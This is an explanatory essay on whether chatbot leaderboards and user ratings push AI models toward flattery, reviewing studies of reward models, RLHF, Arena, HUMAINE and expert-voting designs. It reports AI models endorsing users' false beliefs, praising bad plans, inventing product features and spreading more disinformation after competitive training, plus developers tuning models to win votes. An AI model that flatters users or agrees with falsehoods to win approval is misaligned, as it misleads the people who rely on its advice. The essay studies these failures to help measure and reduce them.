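The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a simulated user suggested a wrong answer or objected to the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. This happened slightly more often after objections such as "Are you sure?" than after tentative suggestions.

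So the reward models scored corrections higher on most questions, even though the paper is about how RLHF amplifies sycophancy. But a chatbot that learns to confirm a third of its users' mistakes would still give poor advice.

The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With more candidates, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A chatbot was also more sycophantic across all the questions after full RLHF than before it.

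These experiments support the mechanism well, but they don't show how strongly it affects the chatbots people use. The researchers didn't train a reward model on Arena's votes. They also told the language model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, which may differ from what it would write without those instructions.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, so the chatbot keeps as much as possible of what it learned from people's other preferences. If agreement wins with odds of 1.12 to one, the penalty would be 0.113, which would cancel its advantage. If the reward model already scored corrections high enough to keep agreement from rising, the penalty would be zero.

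The researchers proved that this is the smallest change that works, but they didn't train a chatbot with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The difficult part is recognising when a chatbot agrees with a falsehood, especially if it only implies agreement. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training may teach the chatbot to exploit them. The correction also only stops sycophancy from increasing, so an already sycophantic model would stay that way.

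### What happens when models compete for an audience?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages and, in some versions, on the audience's comments as well.

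Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. These problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, rising 189% from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

When people compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, they chose the one written after training 520 times out of 925, or 56%. So a model trained on a simulated audience can also appeal to real people, although El and Zou checked this only for sales.

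However, the results don't show that winning requires deception. Llama's posts won more votes after training while disinformation in them fell, from 7.8% to 5.5% in one version. In sales, one version of Qwen gained almost nothing with the audience, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. That increase can hardly have come from winning over the audience, and may be a side effect of the training. The models were also writing advertisements and slogans, where exaggeration helps more than it does in most requests to a chatbot.

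### What theory predicts about competition for rank

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study companies that can spend money to raise their benchmark scores without improving their models. They assume that each company knows how good its rivals' models are and that rewards depend only on rank. They prove that such competition generally has no stable outcome, because at least one company can always gain by changing how much it spends.

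For example, suppose company A's model scores 80 and company B's scores 78. First place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and each extra point costs 1. B can spend 3 to take the lead with 81, so A has reason to spend 2 to reach 82. They keep raising their scores until another round would cost B more than first place is worth, and B does better to spend nothing. But then A doesn't need to spend anything either, and once A stops, B can afford to overtake it again.

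Their remedy is for the benchmark's organiser to give every model the same training on the task before testing it. In a case study, after 3,000 steps of this shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. This would suit Arena poorly because AI companies won't hand over their best models for it to train, and if they did, training every model on votes could make them all more flattering.

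*Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of French and English language models, includes a theoretical model of how developers decide how much benchmark data to train on. Using this data carries a cost and a risk of being caught and punished. Depending on how large the cost and risk are, either nobody trains on the benchmark, or everyone does so to the same extent and nobody gains an advantage. Tuning for flattery might follow the same pattern, except that flattery is much harder to detect than copied test questions.

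Competition doesn't guarantee variety either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) includes an example in which a strong new model becomes available and two competing platforms both switch to it, leaving users with less common tastes worse off. If people who want blunt answers are a minority, companies might neglect them in the same way.

Raman and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern in Arena's real ratings. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-placed model shrank by 53%, but developers kept some of their distinct strengths. Google's and Meta's models were relatively better at creative writing, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively better at following instructions. Developers also tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. However, because these categories describe tasks rather than manner, every company could have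 made its models more flattering without it showing up in this analysis.

### What pulls the other way?

Goedecke argues that people judge sample answers differently from how they choose a model for real work. Someone comparing two answers for fun may prefer a long, friendly one, but someone fixing broken code will use whichever model fixes it fastest. His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which many people considered the best model for most of 2024 even though it did relatively poorly on Arena. The example shows that a model can succeed without winning the most votes, though it relies on the model's reputation among programmers rather than measured use.

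Business buyers should strengthen this effect. They can test models on their own tasks, and they often pay by the token, which makes padding expensive. But a company that wants a chatbot for its customers may have as much reason as a leaderboard voter to prefer an agreeable model, and possibly more, since pleased customers may spend more.

Companies also want good scores on tests with known answers, not just on Arena, which limits how much accuracy they can give up to make a model more likeable. Flattering users doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem. But a model can be excellent at mathematics and still give in when a user insists on something false, so these tests are better at preserving a model's ability than its candour.

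The risk to a developer's reputation is a further check. The tuned version of Maverick embarrassed Meta, and Zuckerberg said that optimising too much for leaderboards had led the company astray. But people noticed it partly because it was so gushing and different from the version they could download. They would be much less likely to notice a model that was only slightly too agreeable.

All these forces are strongest where mistakes soon become obvious, as in programming. They are weaker when someone asks about a quarrel, a business idea or a retirement plan, because the person may never connect the outcome with the chatbot's advice. People also go back to chatbots they enjoy. In the 2026 experiment where participants picked a chatbot to keep talking to, more than half picked the sycophantic one. A company that ignored Arena and watched only how often its users returned could therefore reward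 flattery too.

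## Have models become more flattering, and are leaderboards the reason?

Chatbots don't seem to have become more flattering overall since mid-2025, although one kind of flattery has grown. Competing for leaderboard rank has made at least one model more pleasing, but there is little evidence that it has had this effect on chatbots in general. The ratings that companies collect from their own users are at least as likely a cause.

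If competition for rank makes chatbots more flattering, newer models should flatter more than older ones, and the increase should be largest at the companies that try hardest to win votes. Flattery should also fall when a company stops caring about its rank. A rise in flattery alone wouldn't prove much, because anything else that rewards pleasing answers would have the same effect.

### Do newer models flatter more?

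Models on the HUMAINE leaderboard have not become more flattering. Prolific found a correlation of only about +0.01 between the order in which models joined the leaderboard and their sycophancy scores. Newer models were, if anything, slightly less likely to win with an answer that was longer or more flattering but less effective.

With 51 models, the margin of error on such a correlation is about ±0.28, so the result rules out a strong trend but not a mild one. Prolific's trend figures also begin in mid-2025, two years after Arena's first ranking. If competition for votes had already made models flattering by then, and they had stayed so, HUMAINE would show no change.

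Individual companies' models can also change a lot while the average stays flat. One developer, which Prolific doesn't name, had a flagship that went from being one of the most sycophantic models on HUMAINE to roughly neutral in a single generation.

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) covered a wider range of tests. Queen and Zou repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026, then estimated how much of each original effect remained. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. For example, newer models mostly no longer abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it.

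Models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers, however, was stronger than in the original experiment. A current chatbot is therefore less likely to give up a right answer because the user objects, but it may be more likely to praise a business plan because the user obviously loves it.

One possible reason for the split is that developers fix the mistakes that tests can catch. It's easy to score whether a model sticks to a correct answer, but there is no answer key for how much praise a poem deserves. Developers are also most likely to work on well-known failures, so the findings that no longer hold may exaggerate how much more candid models have become in general.

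The Russian magazine TechInsider covered this research under a headline saying that models flatter more and more (Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). That conclusion is too broad to draw from one result that grew stronger, especially since *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no substantial rise in flattery across the models it tested. But the growth in praise is the best evidence that something still rewards developers for pleasing people. Pressure from leaderboards and pressure from user ratings fit this evidence equally well.

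### Why does flattery decide more contests?

Newer models on HUMAINE aren't more sycophantic, but the share of contests decided on length and flattery has risen from 6.6% toward 9%. Over roughly the same period, the margin by which wins on substance exceeded wins on length and flattery shrank from about 10 percentage points to about 6.

Prolific's explanation is that models have become closer in quality, so a pleasant manner more often breaks a near tie. Its odds ratios, 1.28 for substance and 1.12 for flattery, show how this could happen. The number of standard deviations of substance, *x*, that cancels out one of flattery is:

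$$1.28^{x} = 1.12 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x = \frac{\ln 1.12}{\ln 1.28} \approx 0.46$$

Suppose model A gives the better answers and model B's answers are one standard deviation more flattering. The table shows how A does as its advantage in substance shrinks.

| A's lead in substance (standard deviations) | A's share of votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.46 | 50% |
| 0 | 47% |

Voters like flattery equally in every row, but B wins more often as A's advantage disappears. A company can be blunt while its model is far ahead, but flattery helps it more once rivals catch up, when further gains in substance may also be harder to make.

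This is more a reason to worry about future models than evidence about current ones. The trend is also uncertain. The early figures imply about 2.5 wins on substance for every win on surface, and the later ones about 1.7. But Prolific reports a ratio of 2.49 for the whole period, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. Rounding or an uneven spread of votes over time might explain the difference.

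### Do high rank and flattery go together?

Flattery doesn't lead to high rankings on HUMAINE, where the models that rely on it sit near the bottom. Anthropic's Claude models climbed more than ten places in one generation while moving from wordy answers that relied on style to more effective ones. The newer models were also better at the tasks, so cutting the padding may not have won them the votes, but it clearly didn't prevent the rise.

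Two models were in the top ten both on HUMAINE and in IT之家's early September list for Arena. Claude Fable 5, then first on Arena, stayed fourth on HUMAINE when Prolific adjusted for flattery. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth on HUMAINE after the same adjustment. On Arena, its standard version was seventh and a version that reasons for longer was fourth. If the two models had owed their places to flattery, both should have dropped. But two models from one company are a very small sample.

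Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company says it used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude pushed back, held its position, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The relationship figure overlaps with the finding by Meta's researchers that Arena's voters particularly favoured agreement on moral and interpersonal claims. Votes might explain this overlap, or it might simply be hard to tell people that they are partly to blame for their marriage problems.

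OpenAI's results offer some support for the idea that models lose votes by being candid. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 won on HUMAINE with relatively little flattery, but OpenAI had no model in Arena's top eight in the week of 9–15 November, according to IT之家. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in human preference rankings. Voters may be ranking the models lower because they flatter less, but voters may also find them dull, or the tests may suit OpenAI's strengths. OpenAI's November models were also newer than the ones Prolific scored.

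| Developer | Models in Arena's top eight, 9–15 November 2026 | Evidence about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Sycophancy in 9% of personal-guidance conversations, by its own measure |
| Google | 2, including first place | Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one test and the least on another |
| Meta | 1 | The 2025 Arena version of Maverick was far more enthusiastic than the public one |
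| OpenAI | 0 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had some of HUMAINE's least sycophantic winning answers |

The last column can't be used to rank models by flattery, because it mixes different measures and most of them cover older models than the ones in the ranking. In Google's row, for example, Gemini did worst on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual objections and best on ELEPHANT, which looks at behaviour such as validating the user's feelings and views. A model can do badly on one of these behaviours and well on the other.

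Results also depend on how researchers access a model. Most use an API, the connection that software developers pay for, rather than the website or app that ordinary people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that companies commonly optimise the consumer versions for warmth and rapport. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that even on the same API endpoint, a model's behaviour completely reversed between two tests run two months apart.

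Even a reliable league table wouldn't show whether leaderboards make models more flattering. Strong models win more votes, and because they know more, they may also be less likely to accept a user's mistake. Candid models would then rank highest even if each could gain another 10 or 20 points by flattering. It would be fairer to compare companies that try hard for votes with companies of similar ability that don't, but outsiders can't see how hard each one tries. Private testing gives a hint of that effort. Meta and Google both tested many private variants in early 2025, and by 22 November 2026 the two companies held the top four places, according to IT之家. But their models may rank there because they are better, and nobody has published flattery scores for them on a common scale.

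### What happens when rank matters less?

Maverick is the closest thing to a test of whether leaderboards push developers toward flattering models. The version Meta tuned for Arena was far more enthusiastic than the one it released, for which rank no longer mattered. This is better evidence of that pressure than any trend, but it is a single case, and it concerns enthusiasm rather than agreement with false beliefs.

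The competition has had no wider lull that researchers could learn from. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on Arena on 27 September 2026 and lost it four days later to Gemini 4 Argon, which Gemini 4 Carbon replaced on 29 October.

Some models have nevertheless become less flattering while this race continued. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the chat interface and found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less, though both problems remained substantial. The unnamed developer on HUMAINE moved away from flattery even more sharply. If leaderboard rank does push companies toward flattery, they can still overcome that pressure when they decide to.

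### Have voters' tastes changed?

The pressure on developers also depends on what voters like, and voters have become harder to please. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes between models that stayed the same, such as dated versions that their makers promised not to alter. In the fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, voters rejected both answers 15.5% of the time in 2023 and 23.3% in 2024. The share rose in every pair.

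The researchers used scrambled network addresses to track voters over time. Among those they could follow for at least a month, the share of rejections rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions don't explain the trend, since it also appeared on easy English prompts, at 1.3 points a month. People were not harsher just after seeing a strong model, so they seem to have come to expect more from AI in general.

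Voters can become pickier without becoming less fond of flattery. Chen and colleagues say voters may become pickier by demanding more of an answer or by examining it more closely. Closer reading should catch more of the mistakes that models state confidently, which would help accurate models. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady in 2024, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points.

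That stability makes a large shift in taste less likely. If voters had turned sharply against flattering models, those models should have started losing to opponents they used to beat. But the researchers grouped models by strength, not by how much they flattered. If the flattering model was the stronger one in half the pairs and the weaker one in the other half, the effects of a change in taste would cancel out. The public voting log doesn't include the models' answers, so it can't be used to tell which model was flattering, and it ends in August 2024, well before the current competition.

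Rising standards more directly affect the ratings that companies collect from their own users. As people expect more, an unchanged chatbot will get worse ratings each month, and its maker may conclude that something is wrong. Making the chatbot warmer would be a quick way to raise its ratings again. Rising standards affect Arena's ranking less because they apply to every model being compared.

### What else could make chatbots flattering?

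The best-known flattering chatbot resulted from training on user ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. Users had complained that it praised all their ideas, including plainly harmful ones. According to Губайловский, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on momentary like-or-dislike ratings in training, so the model learned to please people instead of helping them. Arena's votes are not part of that explanation, so a company can evidently produce flattery that users notice within days without a leaderboard. But a like button and an Arena vote both record what someone thinks just after reading an answer, so a developer that gave Arena's votes too much weight could end up with a similar problem.

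Companies also want people to come back, which could reward flattery too, though perhaps a little less than a leaderboard does. Prolific asked participants how likely they were to use the winning model again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.52 when one model was better on nearly every quality, and 4.27 when the participant's overall choice went against at least one of their own ratings, for instance when they preferred a model they trusted less. A leaderboard counts both as one win, but a company that tracks return visits might notice the difference. The gap is small, and it is based on what people said they would do. Some of the mixed wins also went to models that gave useful answers in an annoying manner, so not all of them can be put down to flattery.

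Some warmth is a design choice. In July, TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, relayed a *Forbes* report that a model's personality had become a central question in product design, alongside its test scores. Even without Arena, a company may want a supportive chatbot because it thinks customers will like working with one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* treats the improvement from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5 as a sign that company policy influences these behaviours.

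Other flattery comes from features that Arena's voters don't encounter. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Calacci (2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversation history from 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user increased its overly affirmative answers by 45%. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even when the added material was synthetic and unrelated to the user. Arena's anonymous battles don't include a profile of the voter, so a model could seem fairly candid there and flatter the same person much more in an app that remembers them, a problem that better voting wouldn't fix.

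### How strong is the case against leaderboards?

The case for blaming leaderboards rests on the votes and on Meta's Maverick. Voters give flattery a small bonus, and developers compete over gaps smaller than that bonus. With Maverick, Meta showed that a company can make a model consistently behave the way voters like. Companies could do the same less visibly by training on votes or choosing among private variants, and if all their models became more flattering together, the ranking wouldn't show it. Models' growing tendency to praise what users prefer is the kind of change we would expect if leaderboards were to blame.

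HUMAINE, however, shows no rise in sycophancy among newer models, and the flattering models it tested do badly. Developers have also cut flattery while still competing for rank. Substance wins more votes than flattery, so a company that cared only about rank would have good reason to work on accuracy first. Where the cause of a flattering update is known, as with GPT-4o, it was the company's own ratings.

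The second set of arguments is stronger against the claim that leaderboards have made chatbots in general more flattering than against the more modest claim that chatbots would be somewhat more candid without leaderboards. Flattery could fall for other reasons and still be higher than it would have been without them. Nobody has measured that difference. Doing so would require knowing which signals each developer trained on and how a model would have turned out without Arena's votes.

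The evidence so far shows that trying to rank higher on a leaderboard can make a model more pleasing, and that this happened at Meta in 2025. It is plausible but unproven that leaderboards have also affected the chatbots most people use, and any effect is probably smaller than that of companies' own feedback. Without Arena, developers would still have like buttons, paid raters and data on how often people return, all of which can reward a chatbot for telling people what they want to hear.

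## Does it help to change who votes and what they are asked?

Changing the voters or the questions helps with some problems, but nobody has shown that it reduces the reward for flattery on a leaderboard. Expert voters distinguish good citations from bad ones, and asking voters to write down their reasons may draw their attention to content. The clearest evidence that people turn against a pleasing wrong answer comes from an experiment in which they first learned it was wrong.

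### Voting during real conversations

Many of Arena's visitors come to compare chatbots, so they have little at stake when they vote. Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, collects votes from people who are already using a chatbot for something else.

According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), registered users chat with any model they like in the company's app, which occasionally offers them a comparison. They can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, they see two answers without model names, one from the model they were using and one from a rival. After they vote, the app reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer and encourages them to switch to the winning model.

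People therefore have to continue from the answer they chose, so it is reasonable to expect more careful votes. But Scale didn't test whether the nudge or the real conversation made any difference, and its voters still responded strongly to presentation. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Answers with more formatting also won more often.

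So did a longer loading time, which is surprising, since people usually dislike waiting. Scale suspects that voters take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the link. The table shows how four models' ranks changed when Scale adjusted for each feature.

| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted for loading time | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all three |
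|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

OpenAI's o3 often answered without formatting codes, so users saw plain text. That probably explains why it rose four places when Scale adjusted for formatting alone.

Scale didn't measure warmth or flattery. Voting in the middle of a real conversation could even make flattery more effective, because by then people may have explained their own plan and want to hear that it's good.

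Showdown does more to stop developers from tuning models to its voters. It ranks only publicly available models, and Scale doesn't share the votes behind the ranking. Scale also withholds similar data for 60 days after collection, but it sells training data, and its policy allows it to share such data after that. Because the votes are private, outsiders can't check the results.

The design requires a chat service that people already use. By contrast, Compar:IA lets anyone vote without an account, and Termignon and colleagues report that it collected its 250,000 votes without paying participants.

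### Clinicians and scientists as voters

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical leaderboard open only to clinicians. Those in the US prove they are licensed, then ask their own questions and compare answers from two unnamed models. They spend a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers, and a mean of two and a half minutes.

These voters still favored bold text. An answer with one standard deviation more of it had 88% higher odds of winning, a bigger effect than on any of the general leaderboards. More lists lowered the odds by 33%, and length had no clear effect after adjusting for the other features. With only 1,571 votes, these estimates are very uncertain, and bold and lists often appear together, so their effects are hard to separate. Adjusting for style left most of the ranking unchanged, but the leading model lost 46 points and fell to third.

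Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may still care a lot about accuracy, since it can't decide a vote when both answers are right. One voter recognised a sign of Alzheimer's disease in a microscope image and noticed that the losing model had described a structure that wasn't there, an error few ordinary voters would have caught. Even so, Wu and colleagues didn't check the winning answers against the medical facts, and they warn that clinicians may prefer answers that are persuasive but incorrect.

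*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard for questions about scientific research, provides better evidence on experts. It began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, and has collected 20,832 votes. For each question, two models receive the same extracts from published papers, and each writes an answer with citations.

Zhao and colleagues compared their voters with those of Search Arena, where the general public compares chatbots that search the web. The table shows the coefficients for length and citations.

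| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | +0.141 | +0.33 |
| More citations | +0.039 | +0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | +0.155 | +0.29 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | −0.154 | +0.27 |

Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while SciArena's voters penalised irrelevant ones. A bad citation makes a claim look better supported than it is, so this is fairly direct evidence that experts are less impressed by false signs of support. It isn't conclusive, because the two sites attract different questions, a language model judged SciArena's citations, and the hour of training SciArena's voters received may have helped as much as their expertise.

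SciArena also tells models to write in plain text and uses another model to remove any remaining formatting. Any leaderboard could do this without recruiting scientists, though voters would lose formatting that helps them read.

When the researchers looked at the same answers again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time, and a second expert agreed with them 82% of the time. Zhao and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, also reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. They judged 12 of them wrong and couldn't assess another 17 because the subjects were too far from their own fields.

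Stable votes aren't necessarily correct, since an expert who believes something false will probably still believe it two weeks later. Neither leaderboard measured flattery. In the earlier experiment with practising lawyers, making the weaker document longer often changed their choice.

The main drawback of expert voting is that it produces few votes. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates AI-written literature reviews, describes live expert leaderboards as expensive to expand and uses a fixed dataset of expert votes instead. In about eight months, MedArena collected fewer votes than the 2,400 or so needed to detect a 20-point lead between just two models. Most of its ratings have margins of error of 30 points or more, so it can't yet rank closely matched models.

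### Several questions instead of one

HUMAINE's voters rate the models on task performance, communication, flow and trust before choosing an overall winner. These ratings could show whether voters chose an answer for its accuracy or its charm.

The five ratings overlap a great deal. Prolific used factor analysis to look for hidden quantities that could explain why the ratings rise and fall together, and a single factor explained 65% of their variation. If the ratings had been unrelated, one factor could have explained only about a fifth. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which people form one overall impression and then give similar answers to every question.

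The extra questions still reveal conflicts that a single vote would hide. In about 17% of votes that picked a winner, at least one of the four ratings favoured the losing model. Some people chose a model they trusted less, most often in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. Others chose the friendlier answer even though it had accomplished less. An operator could use these conflicts to find models that people like but don't trust.

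However, HUMAINE's overall vote still rewards flattery and unearned confidence, even though voters consider task performance and trust before casting it. Prolific hasn't compared this with a version that asks only one question, so the extra questions may have reduced this effect without removing it. The extra questions can't help when the voter hasn't noticed a mistake. Someone who wrongly believes their retirement plan is on track will give high ratings for both task performance and trust to an answer that says so.

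Each HUMAINE comparison costs roughly £2.25 in participants' pay.

### Making voters give reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Social Arena* by giving voters rules and requiring them to explain their choices. Their leaderboard, SocialArena, tests how well models handle social situations. In one scene, a successful founder meets a former colleague whose job may be at risk. Two models each write the founder's next reply and private thoughts.

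At least three trained annotators judge each pair. They compare how well the models understood the characters' emotions, intentions and beliefs, and then how appropriate the replies were. They must point to specific content and may not use vague praise such as "clearer" or "more thorough". The majority decides, and Wang and colleagues discard the comparison if all three annotators disagree.

Some of the rules directly discourage empty validation. A response that wrongly infers what a character thinks or feels loses that part of the comparison, whatever its other qualities. Annotators should be careful about rewarding sympathy for someone who has cheated or stolen, and they should put a character's long-term interests ahead of a quick compromise.

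The winning answer was longer in only 51.05% of comparisons, so length seems to have made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to the criteria and written reasons. But they also told the models to keep spoken replies between one and three sentences long, and the typical difference in length between winner and loser was three tokens, so voters had few chances to favour a much longer answer. They didn't run a version without written reasons, so it isn't clear that the reasons helped.

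In a small experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, participants explained their choices and showed no preference for sycophantic answers. That experiment didn't have a comparison group that chose without explaining, either.

SocialArena's annotators have two advantages over someone asking a model for advice. The scene contains the relevant facts, so they can check whether a model has invented something. They also judge replies to a fictional character, so they have no plan or belief of their own to defend. The second advantage might matter more than the written reasons, because flattery may be easier to recognise when it's aimed at someone else.

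Recruiting and training the annotators cost $132,400 for 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 a vote. At that price, the 2,400 votes needed to detect a 20-point lead between two models would cost about $18,000, while Arena gets its votes free.

### Counting some wins more than others

Prolific also plans to weight votes by how likely people say they are to use the winning model again. It hasn't published a test of this, but judging by its existing figures, the effect would probably be small.

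Suppose two models each win 50 of 100 battles. All of model A's wins are clear ones, with an average reuse score of 4.52, and all of model B's are mixed ones, with 4.27. If each win counts in proportion to its score, A's share of the total becomes:

$$\frac{50 \times 4.52}{50 \times 4.52 + 50 \times 4.27} \approx 51.4\%$$

That is worth about 10 rating points, and real models would differ by less because each has both kinds of win.

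Weighting votes by intended reuse could also backfire. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot. If leaderboard voters felt the same way, flattery would win a model votes and also give those votes more weight.

### Asking again after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rating a chatbot after learning how its advice turned out. They trained two versions of a small Llama model to advise shoppers. One learned from ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated purchase. In both cases, a language model simulated the customers and gave the ratings.

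The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot about the products because the shop listing hid their features. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone rated the chatbot a second time.

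| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot gave much worse advice. In an example from the study, a model trained on immediate ratings claims that two products have 8K resolution, when none of the available products does. The second ratings clearly favoured the more truthful chatbot. This is strong evidence that delaying ratings can help voters detect a pleasing wrong answer, as long as they learn the truth in the meantime.

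Shopping for a television is an easy case, because the product either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the researchers immediately told buyers whether theirs did. Participants also rated one chatbot each instead of choosing between two. Outside an experiment, bad advice sometimes turns out well by luck, and good advice sometimes fails.

People may also never find out that an answer was wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on advice against their own values, often with regret, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief from the chatbot. These cases are rare, and the ratings came only from people who chose to give them, but the contrast suggests that delaying the vote would not lead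 people to mark down a false answer they still believed.

A live leaderboard would face practical problems too. Arena would have to contact its visitors again, and those who replied might be unusually pleased or angry. It would also have to decide how long to wait before asking them. The top-ranked model can change within days, so a ranking based on votes cast three months later would mostly cover models that newer ones had already overtaken.

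With Liang and colleagues' method, voters don't have to wait for the real outcome, because a language model can simulate the likely one before they vote. But the simulation has to include the relevant facts. If it left out inflation, for example, the flawed retirement plan would look fine.

### How many voters have to notice a mistake?

A correct answer can win even if most voters miss the mistake in its rival. Suppose a fraction *q* of voters notice the mistake, and 90% of them choose the correct answer. The rest slightly prefer the more flattering, incorrect one, so only 47% of them choose the correct answer. Its share of the votes is:

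$$0.90q + 0.47(1-q)$$

The correct answer wins half the votes when about 7% of voters notice the mistake. If 30% notice, it wins 60% of the votes, a lead of about 70 rating points. But if voters who miss the mistake choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, 20% of voters have to notice it for the answers to tie.

Expert voters are therefore the best option when a specialist would recognise the mistake. A financial planner would probably see that the retirement plan ignored inflation. Written reasons would help only if the voter already knew about inflation and needed prompting to consider it. Otherwise, they could honestly write that the flattering answer explained the plan well. The vote would have to be delayed by twenty years to reveal the problem, but a delay could work well for a recipe, a repair or a purchase, where people see the result within days.

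Advice about personal quarrels is harder to judge, because specialists may disagree about who was at fault, and someone whose relationship ends after they follow a chatbot's advice may still think the advice was right. Using judges who have clear rules and no stake in the quarrel, as SocialArena does, seems more promising than asking the person who wrote the question. But judges of a user's quarrel would usually have only one side of the story, whereas SocialArena's annotators can read the whole scene.

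A leaderboard could combine these methods by sending a sample of its visitors' questions to independent experts and comparing the experts' votes with the visitors'. If a model did much better with visitors than with experts, the operator could investigate whether it was winning by telling people what they wanted to hear. MedArena and SciArena don't make this comparison, because their experts mostly vote on answers to their own questions.

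## Can a leaderboard score what an answer achieved instead of how much it pleased?

A leaderboard can score part of what an answer achieved by checking whether a claim is true, whether a command worked, and whether a model did what it reports having done. Arena started checking all three in 2026, and the checks can catch mistakes that voters miss. But none is designed to catch a chatbot that goes along with a user's mistaken belief, and they are of little use for personal advice, where flattery may do the most harm.

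### What Agent Arena counts

Agent Arena ranks models on whole jobs, such as writing software or analysing a company's finances. A visitor gives the job to one agent, a model that can run commands, search the web and edit files. The visitor gets no second answer to compare, so Arena assigns a model to each session at random and looks for signals of how well the work went. The first version of the ranking used five signals.

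| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on the task is "approve" | User's clicks |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user praises the work more often than they complain | User's messages |
| Steerability | The user corrects the agent and accepts its fix | User's messages |
| Bash recovery | The agent recovers quickly after a command fails | The computer |
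| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | The computer |

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average across all models. If users confirm success on 70% of one model's tasks and the overall average is 64%, the model scores +6 points. Arena then averages the model's scores on the five signals. Tasks are assigned at random, so no model gets easier ones except by chance.

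Three of the five still depend on the user's reaction, and one of those is praise. Steerability could even reward sycophancy. If a user wrongly insists that the agent misread a file, the agent scores a success by changing its correct work and may score a failure by defending it.

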